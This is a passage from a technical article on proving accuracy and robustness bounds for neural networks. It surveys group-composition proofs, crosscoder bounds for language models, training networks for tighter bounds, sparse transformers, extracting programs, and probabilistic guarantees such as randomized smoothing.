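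Two groups had already published explanations of these networks. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents reorderings as matrices and multiplies them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron helps test whether the result belongs to a certain subset, such as the reorderings that move the second object to fourth place. Both had found real patterns in individual neurons, but they disagreed about the algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* uses this disagreement to show why the field needs a standard for choosing between explanations.

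Wu and colleagues found a pattern that accounts for both. A typical circuit in these networks uses five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Reordering the five objects rearranges the points in the same way. The circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and adds up the neurons' outputs. A different pair of inputs produces the same 25 terms in a different order, so the score of an answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one. An idealised network that is right on one pair of inputs must therefore be right on all 14,400.

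Their proof labels each neuron with its place in this scheme and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the scheme exactly.
2. Run it once to find its margin, the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

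This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage grows with the size of the group, because the operations per neuron grow with the square of the number of reorderings instead of the cube.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof based on Stander's explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all of them, because the possible difference between the real and the idealised network was larger than the margin. The new proof gave an average bound of 50.4%. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost none for about half.

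Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks didn't follow the scheme. In some, a direction that should be the same throughout a circuit varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had larger weights and a higher training loss, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Excluding the networks that deviate in either way leaves 55, with an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the deviating networks contributed essentially nothing to the overall average.

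In these networks, then, a vacuous bound was usually a sign of a wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that this isn't always the case. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and the proof based on Stander's explanation may have assumed a worse case than necessary. So a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight one is strong evidence for it.

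Experiments that intervene on the network can fail to expose a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues tested their explanation with such interventions and found no evidence against it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that Stander's explanation could not fit, and got qualitatively similar results.

The 45 successful proofs also show that a remainder isn't always an obstacle. These networks have only one hidden layer, so errors have little chance to compound. The proofs are also allowed to be longer than the strictest Max-of-K proofs, since their length grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of reorderings, rather than with the number of weights alone.

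### From toy tasks to language models

Filan raised an objection to drawing general lessons from these two studies. Group theory is the mathematics of symmetry, so it isn't surprising that symmetry shortens the proofs, and language seems much less symmetrical. Gross replied that he meant something simpler by symmetry, namely that some details of the input don't matter and that the network treats certain cases alike. He expects both to be true of language, where synonyms, for example, should mostly behave the same way.

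His plan for testing this used crosscoders. Before the proof begins, researchers run the language model on a whole dataset and record which of the crosscoder's features are active on each token, and how strongly. This step takes a lot of computation but doesn't count towards proof length. The proof then works out the score the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect, by converting the recorded features directly into the model's last layer. Next it converts the features into the first layer and measures how far the results are from the real inputs. Finally, it has to bound how much these errors could change the model's output.

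Doing this last step separately for every text would save no computation over brute force. If the effects of features simply added up, the proof could save a lot by sending each feature through the network once and combining the results. But features interact wherever a neuron responds to several of them, so the proof must also bound these interactions.

Gross chose to bound the features' effects in pairs. Suppose 100 features are active at once. If the proof considers each feature only on its own, it has to allow for 99 others at every neuron, each disturbing the result as much as if it were the strongest feature there. With pairs, the proof can compare each feature with the one that dominates a given neuron. If the neuron responds mainly to that feature, the other contributions should be small. If some are large, researchers know where the crosscoder's account is incomplete and can look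 for structure there or move on to groups of three.

Gross didn't expect this to produce a useful bound for a whole language model. Four weeks into the project, he told Filan that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. He mainly wanted to find out which interactions would add the most error to a proof, since those most need a better explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports informative bounds only within single layers, which is consistent with his prediction.

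### How far better explanations can go

The remainders that shrank under closer study contained structure that affects the networks' outputs. The doubled frequency in the modular-addition network changes the scores, and the unexplained parts of the group networks determine how they combine their inputs. Replacing such a remainder with random numbers should reveal the structure by making the network perform worse. The attention remainder of the Max-of-K model is different, because random numbers of the same size would be no more harmful than the real ones. More study might explain why that remainder is somewhat larger than random, but not give a reason for its harmlessness that could be used in a short proof.

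Nobody knows how the remainder of a large language model divides between noise and structure not yet understood. Explanations of these models are much less complete than those of the toy networks, so they must still be missing a good deal of structure. But Gross has modest expectations for such models. He told Filan that a proof could probably treat two capitalisations of the same word as one case without losing its bound, but that most existing explanations that go further "would completely destroy the bound".

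Better explanations can make the remainder smaller, but depth also limits how much this helps. Suppose researchers explained enough of a network 1,000 dimensions wide to make every entry of the remainder 100 times smaller. At this width, a worst-case bound on random numbers loosens by a factor of about 32 with each matrix multiplication, so two multiplications would more than cancel the gain. To work across dozens of layers, an explanation would also have to cover how the errors combine from one layer to the next.

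## Changing the network to make proofs easier

Researchers can change the network to fit the explanation better, instead of improving the explanation. Gross told Filan that he doesn't expect proofs about large models trained the way companies train them now, except proofs that amount to running the model and skipping a few near-duplicate inputs. He thought proofs were more likely where the stakes are high enough that people would accept the drawbacks of changing the model to match a partial explanation.

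### Training a network to fit its explanation

In their October 2024 slides, Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning as one way to "fix noise". Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further. Training lowers a number called the loss, so the obvious approach is to add the remainder to it:

loss = task loss + λ × (size of the remainder).

The constant λ sets how much task performance to give up for a smaller remainder. For the Max-of-K model, the measure of the remainder's size could be the largest spread within a row of the attention remainder, which is 1.85. Measuring it requires multiplying four matrices together at every training step, but training computation doesn't count towards proof length.

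This penalty may not help a short proof, however. The product of the four leftover matrices can be small because large terms cancel, and a short proof can't use that cancellation. It makes more sense to penalise the bound itself:

loss = task loss + λ × (proved bound on the remainder).

The recursive bound of 97 consists of sums, absolute values and maxima, so gradient descent can lower it. The bound is proportional to the size of each of the four leftover matrices, so halving every entry in all four would divide it by 16, to about 6, which is less than one step between neighbouring tokens.

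Two of those matrices come from the embedding table E, which the model also needs for copying, so training can't shrink them freely. But Q and K only affect attention, so dividing their leftover entries by four would also bring the bound down to 6 without disturbing the copying. In this model, one could even skip the training and replace Q and K with matrices that produce exactly the rank-one table, apart from the small position term. Fine-tuning is more useful when deleting the remainder would break something and the rest of the network has to adjust.

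Training a network against a measurement often raises its score without giving it the property the measurement was meant to capture. A valid bound doesn't have this weakness, because the argument Q holds for any weights. Gross told Filan he wanted proofs for a similar reason, because they give a powerful optimiser a target it can't exploit. The network could still lose abilities that neither the task loss nor the theorem covers.

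Gross was advising fine-tuning projects in early 2025, but no published paper seems to report their results. The closest published experiment is in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which uses an error term from the proof as a training penalty. However, it trains the crosscoder, which serves as the explanation of the network, and does not change the network itself.

The penalty is the average size of the contributions to each neuron from all features except the dominant (strongest) one. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplies 30% of the total on average. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. The trade-off looked similar in another family of language models, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

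A moderate penalty also made the dominant features more useful on their own. Keeping only one feature per neuron and token preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in the model's middle layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. But a stronger penalty, which raised the dominant share to 80%, halved the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in that layer. Reducing one error term can increase another because the network stays fixed, and training the network as well might reduce both.

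### Directions with known overlaps

Interference comes from features that the network needs elsewhere. Gross suggested addressing it with derandomization, but only in general terms. A construction for compressed sensing that Ronald DeVore published in 2007 shows how this could work.

Take a layer with 961 dimensions and arrange them in a grid of 31 columns and 31 rows, numbered from 0 to 30. Give each feature its own formula

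f(x) = a + bx + cx² (modulo 31).

There are 31³, or 29,791, choices of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the layer can hold that many features. A feature's direction has the value 1/√31 at the 31 grid points where the row is f(column), and 0 elsewhere. The overlap between two features is then the number of columns where their formulas agree, divided by 31.

The difference between two different formulas is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two. Since 31 is prime, this polynomial is zero in at most two columns, so no overlap can exceed 2/31, or about 0.065. This short argument covers all 444 million pairs. With the same number of random directions, the largest overlap would probably be about 0.2, and confirming that would require checking the pairs.

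These overlaps are a problem because they are never negative and so can't cancel. They average about 1/31, so 49 other active features would typically add 1.6 to a signal of 1. To fix this, we can subtract the same small constant from every coordinate so that each column adds up to zero. Rescaling each column to length 1 then makes every overlap −1/30, 0 or 1/30. The largest is 0.033, and even the best possible arrangement of this many directions in the same space would have a typical overlap of 0.032.

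Suppose the network counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds one half. With up to 14 active features, the interference is at most 14/30, so every reading is correct. With random directions and a largest overlap of 0.2, the same argument works only for up to two active features.

With 50 active features, the upper bound on interference is 1.6, too high for a guarantee, although typical interference is about 0.23. Choosing the directions systematically makes their overlaps easy to bound, but proofs from pairwise overlaps stop working when the number of active features reaches about the square root of the number of dimensions. In 2011, Jean Bourgain and colleagues constructed matrices that provably get past this limit, but only by a tiny amount.

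It is also unclear how to make a trained network use such directions. For input tokens, one could fix the embedding table before training and train everything else, but in later layers, nobody knows beforehand which features the network will need. The network would also have to write each feature exactly along its assigned direction, since any deviation would be a new remainder. There seems to be no published attempt to do this for a proof.

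### Training for tight bounds

The best evidence that training can produce tight bounds comes from image classifiers. Interval bound propagation, which computes an interval for every neuron, usually gives uselessly wide intervals. In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on the intervals themselves:

1. Take a training image and let every pixel vary by up to ε.
2. Propagate the intervals through the network to get an interval for each class's logit.
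3. Take the lower end for the correct class and the upper end for every other class.
4. Compute the usual loss from these worst-case logits and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Suppose the correct class has a logit between 4 and 8 and its rival has one between 1 and 5. The network classifies the original image correctly, with a lead of 3 at the midpoints. But the worst-case logits are 4 and 5, so the loss is computed as if the network had misclassified the image. Training can fix this by increasing the lead or narrowing the intervals. Training usually starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually, because the intervals of an untrained network are too wide to learn from.

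Researchers judge the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly under every allowed change. Newer methods combine the interval loss with the loss on deliberately perturbed images, and use a slower, more precise verifier after training. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported roughly the following results for one such method in 2023, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

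| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 80% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 38% | 26% |

Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the smaller change lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points and the larger one by about forty. In 2024 Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev found that poor tuning had made older methods look worse than they were, so some of the field's apparent progress came from better tuning.

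Training a network for tighter intervals can make it perform worse, partly because the network gives up cancellation. For intervals to stay exact through two linear layers, all the paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If no weight is zero, the sign of each weight in the first matrix must then be the product of a sign for its row and a sign for its column. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has a million signs, but under this rule only 1,999 of them can be chosen freely. Training for tighter intervals pushes a network towards this rule but doesn't enforce it exactly.

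Certified training shows that gradient descent can make a loose bound much tighter, even through several nonlinear layers. But each certificate covers only a box around one image, and accuracy already falls quickly as the box gets bigger.

### Sparse weights

Another approach is to set most of the weights to zero. In a network 1,000 dimensions wide, a worst-case bound loosens by a factor of about 32 at each multiplication. If only ten terms in each sum were nonzero, that factor would fall to about 3.

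In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" aims for interpretable networks and doesn't try to prove bounds. It measures interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, it searches for the smallest circuit that can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is replaced by its average value. The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss on Python code.

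Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. But making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability.

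Interference remains a problem even in small circuits. The circuit for closing strings uses nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283, and some parts left out of the description add another 1,217. A proof would have to show that the unused connections don't interfere with the circuit.

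The bracket circuit also shows how an explanation can reveal real errors. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal. The full model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists. These failures lower the model's true accuracy, so better proof techniques could not recover the loss.

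*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that they can misrepresent the model. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would output "is" after male names and "when" after female names, instead of the correct "he" and "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these nonsensical answers with over 95% accuracy. Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training.

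One commenter on Drori's post recommended a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which of the other parts to delete. This is close to worst-case ablation and has the same problem. The commenter warned that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor the noise to each input. A proof would have to justify such a restriction.

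Sparsity does seem to make the weights themselves easier to understand. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an individual explanation, which isn't true of ordinary models. Many large models already have a milder form of sparsity called "mixture of experts", in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Gross pointed out to Filan that this should make even a brute-force proof for DeepSeek-V3, which has over 600 billion weights, about as long as one for a model with 40 billion.

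### Drowning the remainder in noise

One could add random noise of a known size to the network's internal values, in training and in use, instead of shrinking the remainder. The network would have to learn signals strong enough to stand out from this noise, so a remainder much weaker than the noise could hardly affect the answer.

Suppose every coordinate of a layer's state receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*, and the remainder shifts the state by a vector of length δ. Removing the shift changes the probability of any later outcome, including a correct answer, by at most about 0.4 × δ/*s*. If δ is a tenth of *s*, the limit is about four percentage points.

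Adding fresh noise in every layer could in principle stop small errors from compounding, because the limits for successive layers then add up instead of multiplying. If the layers are replaced by their explained versions one at a time, each replacement changes the final probabilities by no more than that layer's limit. Replacing ten layers, each with δ at a hundredth of *s*, would change the probability of a correct answer by at most four percentage points in total.

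However, δ is the length of the entire shift. If the remainder shifts each of 1,000 neurons by a tenth of *s*, its length is 3.2 times *s* and the limit is vacuous. A later neuron could average over the 1,000 and recover the signal clearly. The proof also needs a bound on δ within each layer that holds for every state the layer might receive. That bound still loosens if the layer multiplies several matrices or has many undecided neurons.

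Training could also reduce the noise's effect by making all the network's signals larger, so it would have to penalise large weights or activations. The noise would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and it would have to stay on after training, because the guarantee covers the noisy network.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) tries a related method that penalises a network during training for sensitivity to noise. This takes only one extra run of the network per training step. On two toy tasks, including modular addition, the penalty helped the network move sooner from memorising examples to generalising. But a proof needs more than stability under random noise, because random noise may almost never produce the worst perturbation.

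### Replacing the network with a program

All these methods change what the network computes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function, so a proof about the restructured version would also hold for the original. But the remainder is part of that function, so an exact restructuring has to preserve the remainder's effects.

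A more radical option is to discard the weights and keep only the algorithm. Anyone who understands the explanation of the Max-of-K model can write a program that returns the largest number, and proving it correct is easy. The program is also right on the roughly 13,000 sequences that an average copy of the network gets wrong. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this kind of extraction for very small recurrent networks and obtained working Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

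Gross recommends something similar for larger systems. He told Filan that people should fine-tune and simplify a network, extract what they can understand, and have an AI write a new version from scratch that works on the same principles but is easier to verify. He advised against first committing to deploy the original network "in all of its messiness" and then trying to prove something about it.

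This overlaps with "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that David Dalrymple and many co-authors set out in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. Filan found it unclear whether the proofs should cover the AI itself or the code it writes. Gross preferred the code, and said that a critical system that needs guarantees probably shouldn't have a general language model in the middle of it.

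Verifying code can also take a lot of work. Gross estimated that Linux has 30 million lines of code, which would need between 300 million and three billion lines of proof at the traditional ratio. He thought AI might make it possible to pay for computation instead of experts.

The main objection is that the guarantee then covers a different system. A proof about an extracted program, or about a fine-tuned or sparse copy, doesn't apply to the original network, which may behave differently in the rare cases that made people want a proof. Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training it together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the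 other mark. But the translation is approximate, and its error is another remainder, which would have to be bounded before a proof about the sparse model could carry over.

A proof about a changed network doesn't cover the original, so the changed network has to be the one deployed, and it must be good enough at the job. Image classifiers trained for certification lose a lot of accuracy, and sparse transformers need far more computation. When Filan gave the example of landing aircraft, Gross accepted that some critical jobs might need a complicated system. The AI would then have to understand that system well enough to explain why it works, and he thought it might be possible to turn that explanation into a proof.

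For some tasks it is enough to verify a program that checks the network's answers. When an AI writes a mathematical proof in Lean, people can rely on the proof checker without any guarantee about the AI, provided that the theorem statement matches what they meant. This works only when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and when a wrong answer does no harm before the check is complete.

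## Random sampling in place of worst-case bounds

People who accept a small chance that a bound is wrong can often get a much tighter one. In the AXRP interview, Filan distinguished between running a whole network on random inputs, which anyone can do, and sampling inside a proof. Sampling inside a proof keeps the proof's structure but checks only some of the numbers that take too long to compute in full, such as the entries of a matrix product. Gross liked this idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He had started with ordinary proofs because he understood them better, and because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs.

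### Sampling inputs

Suppose we run a network on *n* inputs, each an independent random draw from the distribution we care about. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the accuracy on this sample exceeds the true accuracy by *t* or more:

P(sample accuracy − true accuracy ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With *n* = 10,000 and *t* = 0.0123, the right-hand side is just under 0.05. An average copy of the Max-of-K model gets about 8 out of 10,000 random sequences wrong, so we could say with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 98.7%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for accuracies near 100%, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises this lower bound to 99.86%. The cubic proof gives a lower bound of only 95.3%.

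The test takes a small fraction of a second and needs no explanation of the network. It would work just as well for Max-of-20, because the inequality doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network. If only average accuracy mattered, there would be little reason to write compact proofs.

Random sampling can miss rare failures. If a failure has probability *p*, then *n* random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np). It takes about 1/*p* inputs to see one failure on average, and about 3/*p* to see at least one with 95% probability. For example, the Max-of-K model is unreliable when all four numbers in a sequence are below about 7, which is true of roughly one sequence in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 sequences would contain none of these about a third of the time.

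Conversely, if a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 inputs, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate that answered a billion requests would fail 300,000 times. ARC's *Competing with sampling* has a more extreme example, in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸, from random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately and multiply, which would take only about three million. (ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that estimates based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.)

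The guarantee also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs someone deliberately chose to make the network fail.

### Sampling entries of the remainder

Filan proposed handling the remainder by picking a row and a column at random, computing the entry where they meet, and repeating. Because the randomness comes from the choice of entries to check, the method is valid even if someone chose the weights maliciously, unlike a method that treats the weights themselves as random.

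Suppose we check 300 randomly chosen entries of the 4,096 in the remainder of the attention-score matrix, and all of them are small. If 1% of the entries were large, we would miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the entries are large. That still allows about 40 large entries, and we don't know how large they could be because we haven't seen any of them.

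This is enough for a bound on accuracy, though not for a claim about every input. In a random sequence of four numbers, the last number is the query and forms a pair with each of the other three. Each pair corresponds to a random entry of the table, so at most about 3% of sequences involve a large entry. (The query also attends to itself, so the 64 diagonal entries need a separate check.) The proof can use the smaller limit for the remaining 97%.

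In the copy of the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, no entry of the remainder is larger than about 1 in absolute value, so two entries in the same row can't differ by more than about 2. Their proof with a limit of 5.67 on this difference reaches an average accuracy of 67.5%. Subtracting three percentage points leaves about 65%, compared with 31.6% for the proof that bounds the remainder recursively with the max row-diff trick. This is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have published such a proof.

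Sampling changes what the program C has to satisfy. Instead of C(M′) ≤ accuracy(M′) for every network M′, the requirement becomes

P(C(M′) ≤ accuracy(M′)) ≥ 0.95 for every M′,

where the probability refers only to C's random choices. A reader who wants to check the result should therefore run C again with new random numbers, because an author could have repeated the sampling until no large entry turned up.

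Sampling saves more computation in larger models. In the Max-of-K model, checking 300 entries takes about half as many multiplications as computing all 4,096. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, checking 300 entries takes about 600 million multiplications, while computing all of them takes 2.5 trillion. But the guarantee is weaker for longer inputs, because each query forms more pairs. With 20 numbers, up to 19% of sequences could involve a large entry. With a thousand tokens, we would have to check about 300,000 entries to lower that bound to 1%.

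### Combining several paths

Gross pointed out a difficulty with matrices that several paths through the network share. The embedding table E, for example, affects the attention scores, the copying and the direct path. He asked whether to sample separately for each path or reuse the same samples, and how to combine the results into a claim about the output.

If training has given the token 40 an unusual vector in E, both the attention scores and the copying table may have large entries for 40. We therefore can't treat problems in different paths as independent and multiply their probabilities. We can still add them, because the chance that at least one of several checks misleads us is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the checks are related. This rule, the union bound, also applies to the share of affected inputs.

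With three paths and a 5% chance of error for each, the total chance of error is at most 15%. Checking 460 entries instead of 300 lowers the chance for each path from 5% to 1%, which is little extra work. Reducing the share of affected inputs is harder, because a share ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples. In deep networks the number of paths multiplies with every layer, and the sums would soon exceed 100%. Gross hadn't worked out the details, but he thought the most naive way of combining paths might be good enough.

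### Multiplying by random vectors

Checking individual entries can easily miss a few large ones. Multiplying the remainder by a random vector avoids this, because every entry contributes to the result.

Let B be any matrix, and let ω₁, …, ωᵣ be *r* random vectors whose coordinates are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance 1. A lemma in *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) gives a limit on the norm of B, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For any α greater than 1,

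‖B‖ ≤ α √(2/π) × (length of the longest Bωᵢ),

except with probability at most α⁻ʳ.

This is because the component of ω in the direction that B stretches most is a normal random number *z*, so Bω has length at least ‖B‖ × |z|. The limit can be wrong for a single vector only if |z| is less than √(π/2)/α. The density of the normal distribution is never above 1/√(2π), so this happens with probability at most 1/α. With *r* vectors, the limit is wrong only if this happens for all of them.

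If B is a product of matrices, we can apply them to the vector one at a time without multiplying them together. For the ten random matrices of width 1,000 from earlier, the product has a norm of about 5.3, while multiplying the separate norms gives 1,024. With ten random vectors and α = 2, the lemma typically gives a bound of about 55, with less than one chance in a thousand of being wrong. For a hundred matrices, the true norm is 16.5 and the lemma gives roughly 70, while the product of the separate norms is 10³⁰. The bound hardly grows with depth because the calculation includes the actual cancellations between the matrices. The calculation takes ten multiplications per weight, so its length grows in proportion to the number of weights, which was Gross's target for a proof.

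The result is still about ten times too high for the ten matrices, because a random vector points mostly in directions that the product doesn't stretch much. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp call the estimate "somewhat crude" and recommend power iteration, which means multiplying a vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose several times, until the direction that the matrix stretches most dominates the result.

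For the attention remainder of the Max-of-K model, each random vector takes about 6,000 multiplications, as many as the entire recursive bound. The recursive bound limits the spread within a row to 97. The exact norm would limit it to 10.7, and power iteration could get close to that. In a model this small, a few rounds of power iteration would take as long as multiplying the matrices, so the method would save computation only in larger models. This calculation is also an illustration, not a published result about the model.

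A bound on the norm covers every input, including rare and maliciously chosen ones. It can be wrong only if all of the random vectors happened to be unrepresentative. Sampling inside a proof can therefore give a kind of guarantee that sampling inputs can't.

But the lemma works only for linear calculations, where a random vector almost always reveals something about the worst direction. A ReLU neuron, for example, might have 100 inputs, each +1 or −1. It adds 1 for each input that matches a stored pattern, subtracts 1 for each mismatch, and then subtracts 99 from the total. The output is 1 if all 100 inputs match and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations triggers the neuron, so random tests will practically never find it.

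Nonlinear steps therefore limit this method just as they limit multiplying out the matrices. Random vectors can bound the error from all four matrices behind the Max-of-K model's attention scores. But in a deeper network, they can bound the error only within each linear stretch, and a proof would still need worst-case methods to carry these errors through the nonlinear steps.

### Randomized smoothing

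Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks with any number of nonlinear layers, without analysing the layers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from an ordinary image classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. In theory g uses the exact probabilities of f's answers, but in practice g estimates them from a finite number of copies.

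Suppose the noise on each coordinate has standard deviation σ, and f gives the most common answer with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Cohen and his co-authors proved that g then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *x*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, R is 0.64. On their scale, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel from black to white or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

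The proof considers every classifier that gives this answer with probability *p* under the noise, and finds the one whose probability falls most when the image is shifted by a distance δ. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). As long as this is above one half, the answer stays the same. The proof assumes the worst about everything in the network except the measured value of *p*, but it does so only once for the whole network, so looseness in the bound can't compound from layer to layer. The noise limits how much a small shift can change the probability, much as noise inside a network would mask a small remainder.

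Because *p* comes from sampling, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and capped this chance at 0.1%. They tested the method with a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and each certificate took 110 seconds.

| Certified distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
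| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These certificates apply only to g. The original network f may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use g, which runs the network many times for each answer. The network also has to classify noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. An alternative is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The denoising introduces errors, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle them. It claims the best certified accuracies so far on three standard image collections, including ImageNet.

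Researchers have also begun to apply smoothing to language models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies properties such as whether a model's response to an image is harmful. This works because sorting the responses into "harmful" and "harmless" turns the model into a classifier. The certificates cover changes to the image but not to the text. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to text, where it has been used much less, partly because running a large language model many times takes a lot of computation.

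*LipNeXt* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. But if all the noisy copies get the same answer, using only twice as many lowers this chance to one in a million for the same certified distance. The large number of runs needed even at 0.1% is a bigger drawback. *LipNeXt* avoids both problems with networks designed to limit how much their output can change, and scales this approach to a billion parameters without any sampling.

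A certificate from either method covers only the inputs near one input. Estimating how often new images have such certificates requires sampling images, so the limits of input sampling apply again.

### Proving one part and sampling the rest

Gross told Filan that he would like to prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or heuristic arguments for the parts that look random. He presented this as his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. Verification researchers already divide the work similarly, though without explaining how the network works.

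Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, study networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. They split the network f into a substitute g and an error f − g:

1. Choose a g for which one can say with certainty what range its outputs lie in.
2. Draw 8,000 random perturbations of an image and measure the error on each.
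3. Take the second-largest of these errors as the limit.
4. Widen the range of g's outputs by this limit.

The resulting range contains the real network's output for at least 99.9% of random perturbations, with 99.7% confidence. The limit could be too low only if at most one of the 8,000 samples fell among the worst 0.1% of perturbations. The expected number is eight, and the chance of getting one or none is 0.3%. The limit covers the whole image at once. Combining separate 99.9% guarantees for each pixel would be useless, because images in one test set have 691,200 pixels and the union bound on the failure probability would be far above 1.

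In an earlier version of the method, g was a small ReLU network, and a conventional verifier computed the range of its outputs. The verifier ran out of time or memory when the perturbations affected too many pixels. Hashemi and colleagues therefore replaced g with the original network followed by a step that moves its output to the nearest mixture of 4,000 sampled outputs. This requires no verifier, because a mixture can't lie outside the range of the outputs it combines. But g now contains the entire network, so the certain part of the guarantee no longer depends on any understanding of the network. The guarantee in effect comes from sampling alone, and an attacker could search the 0.1% of perturbations it doesn't cover.

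Work on controlled systems, such as vehicles, shows more directly what one gives up by sampling the error. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) and *ConDR* (2026) both train a network to estimate which states of a system can lead to danger. Both have a theorem that guarantees a set of safe states if the network's error stays within a limit everywhere. *CARe* proves the limit with an automatic solver, which works only for small networks. *ConDR* instead estimates the limit from 200,000 random samples. With 99.9% confidence, the limit holds for 99% of the sampling distribution, but the theorem requires it to hold everywhere, so *ConDR* doesn't present the result as a formal certificate.

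The real system may also behave differently from the simulator used for sampling. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) allows for this difference by adjusting its limit on prediction errors.

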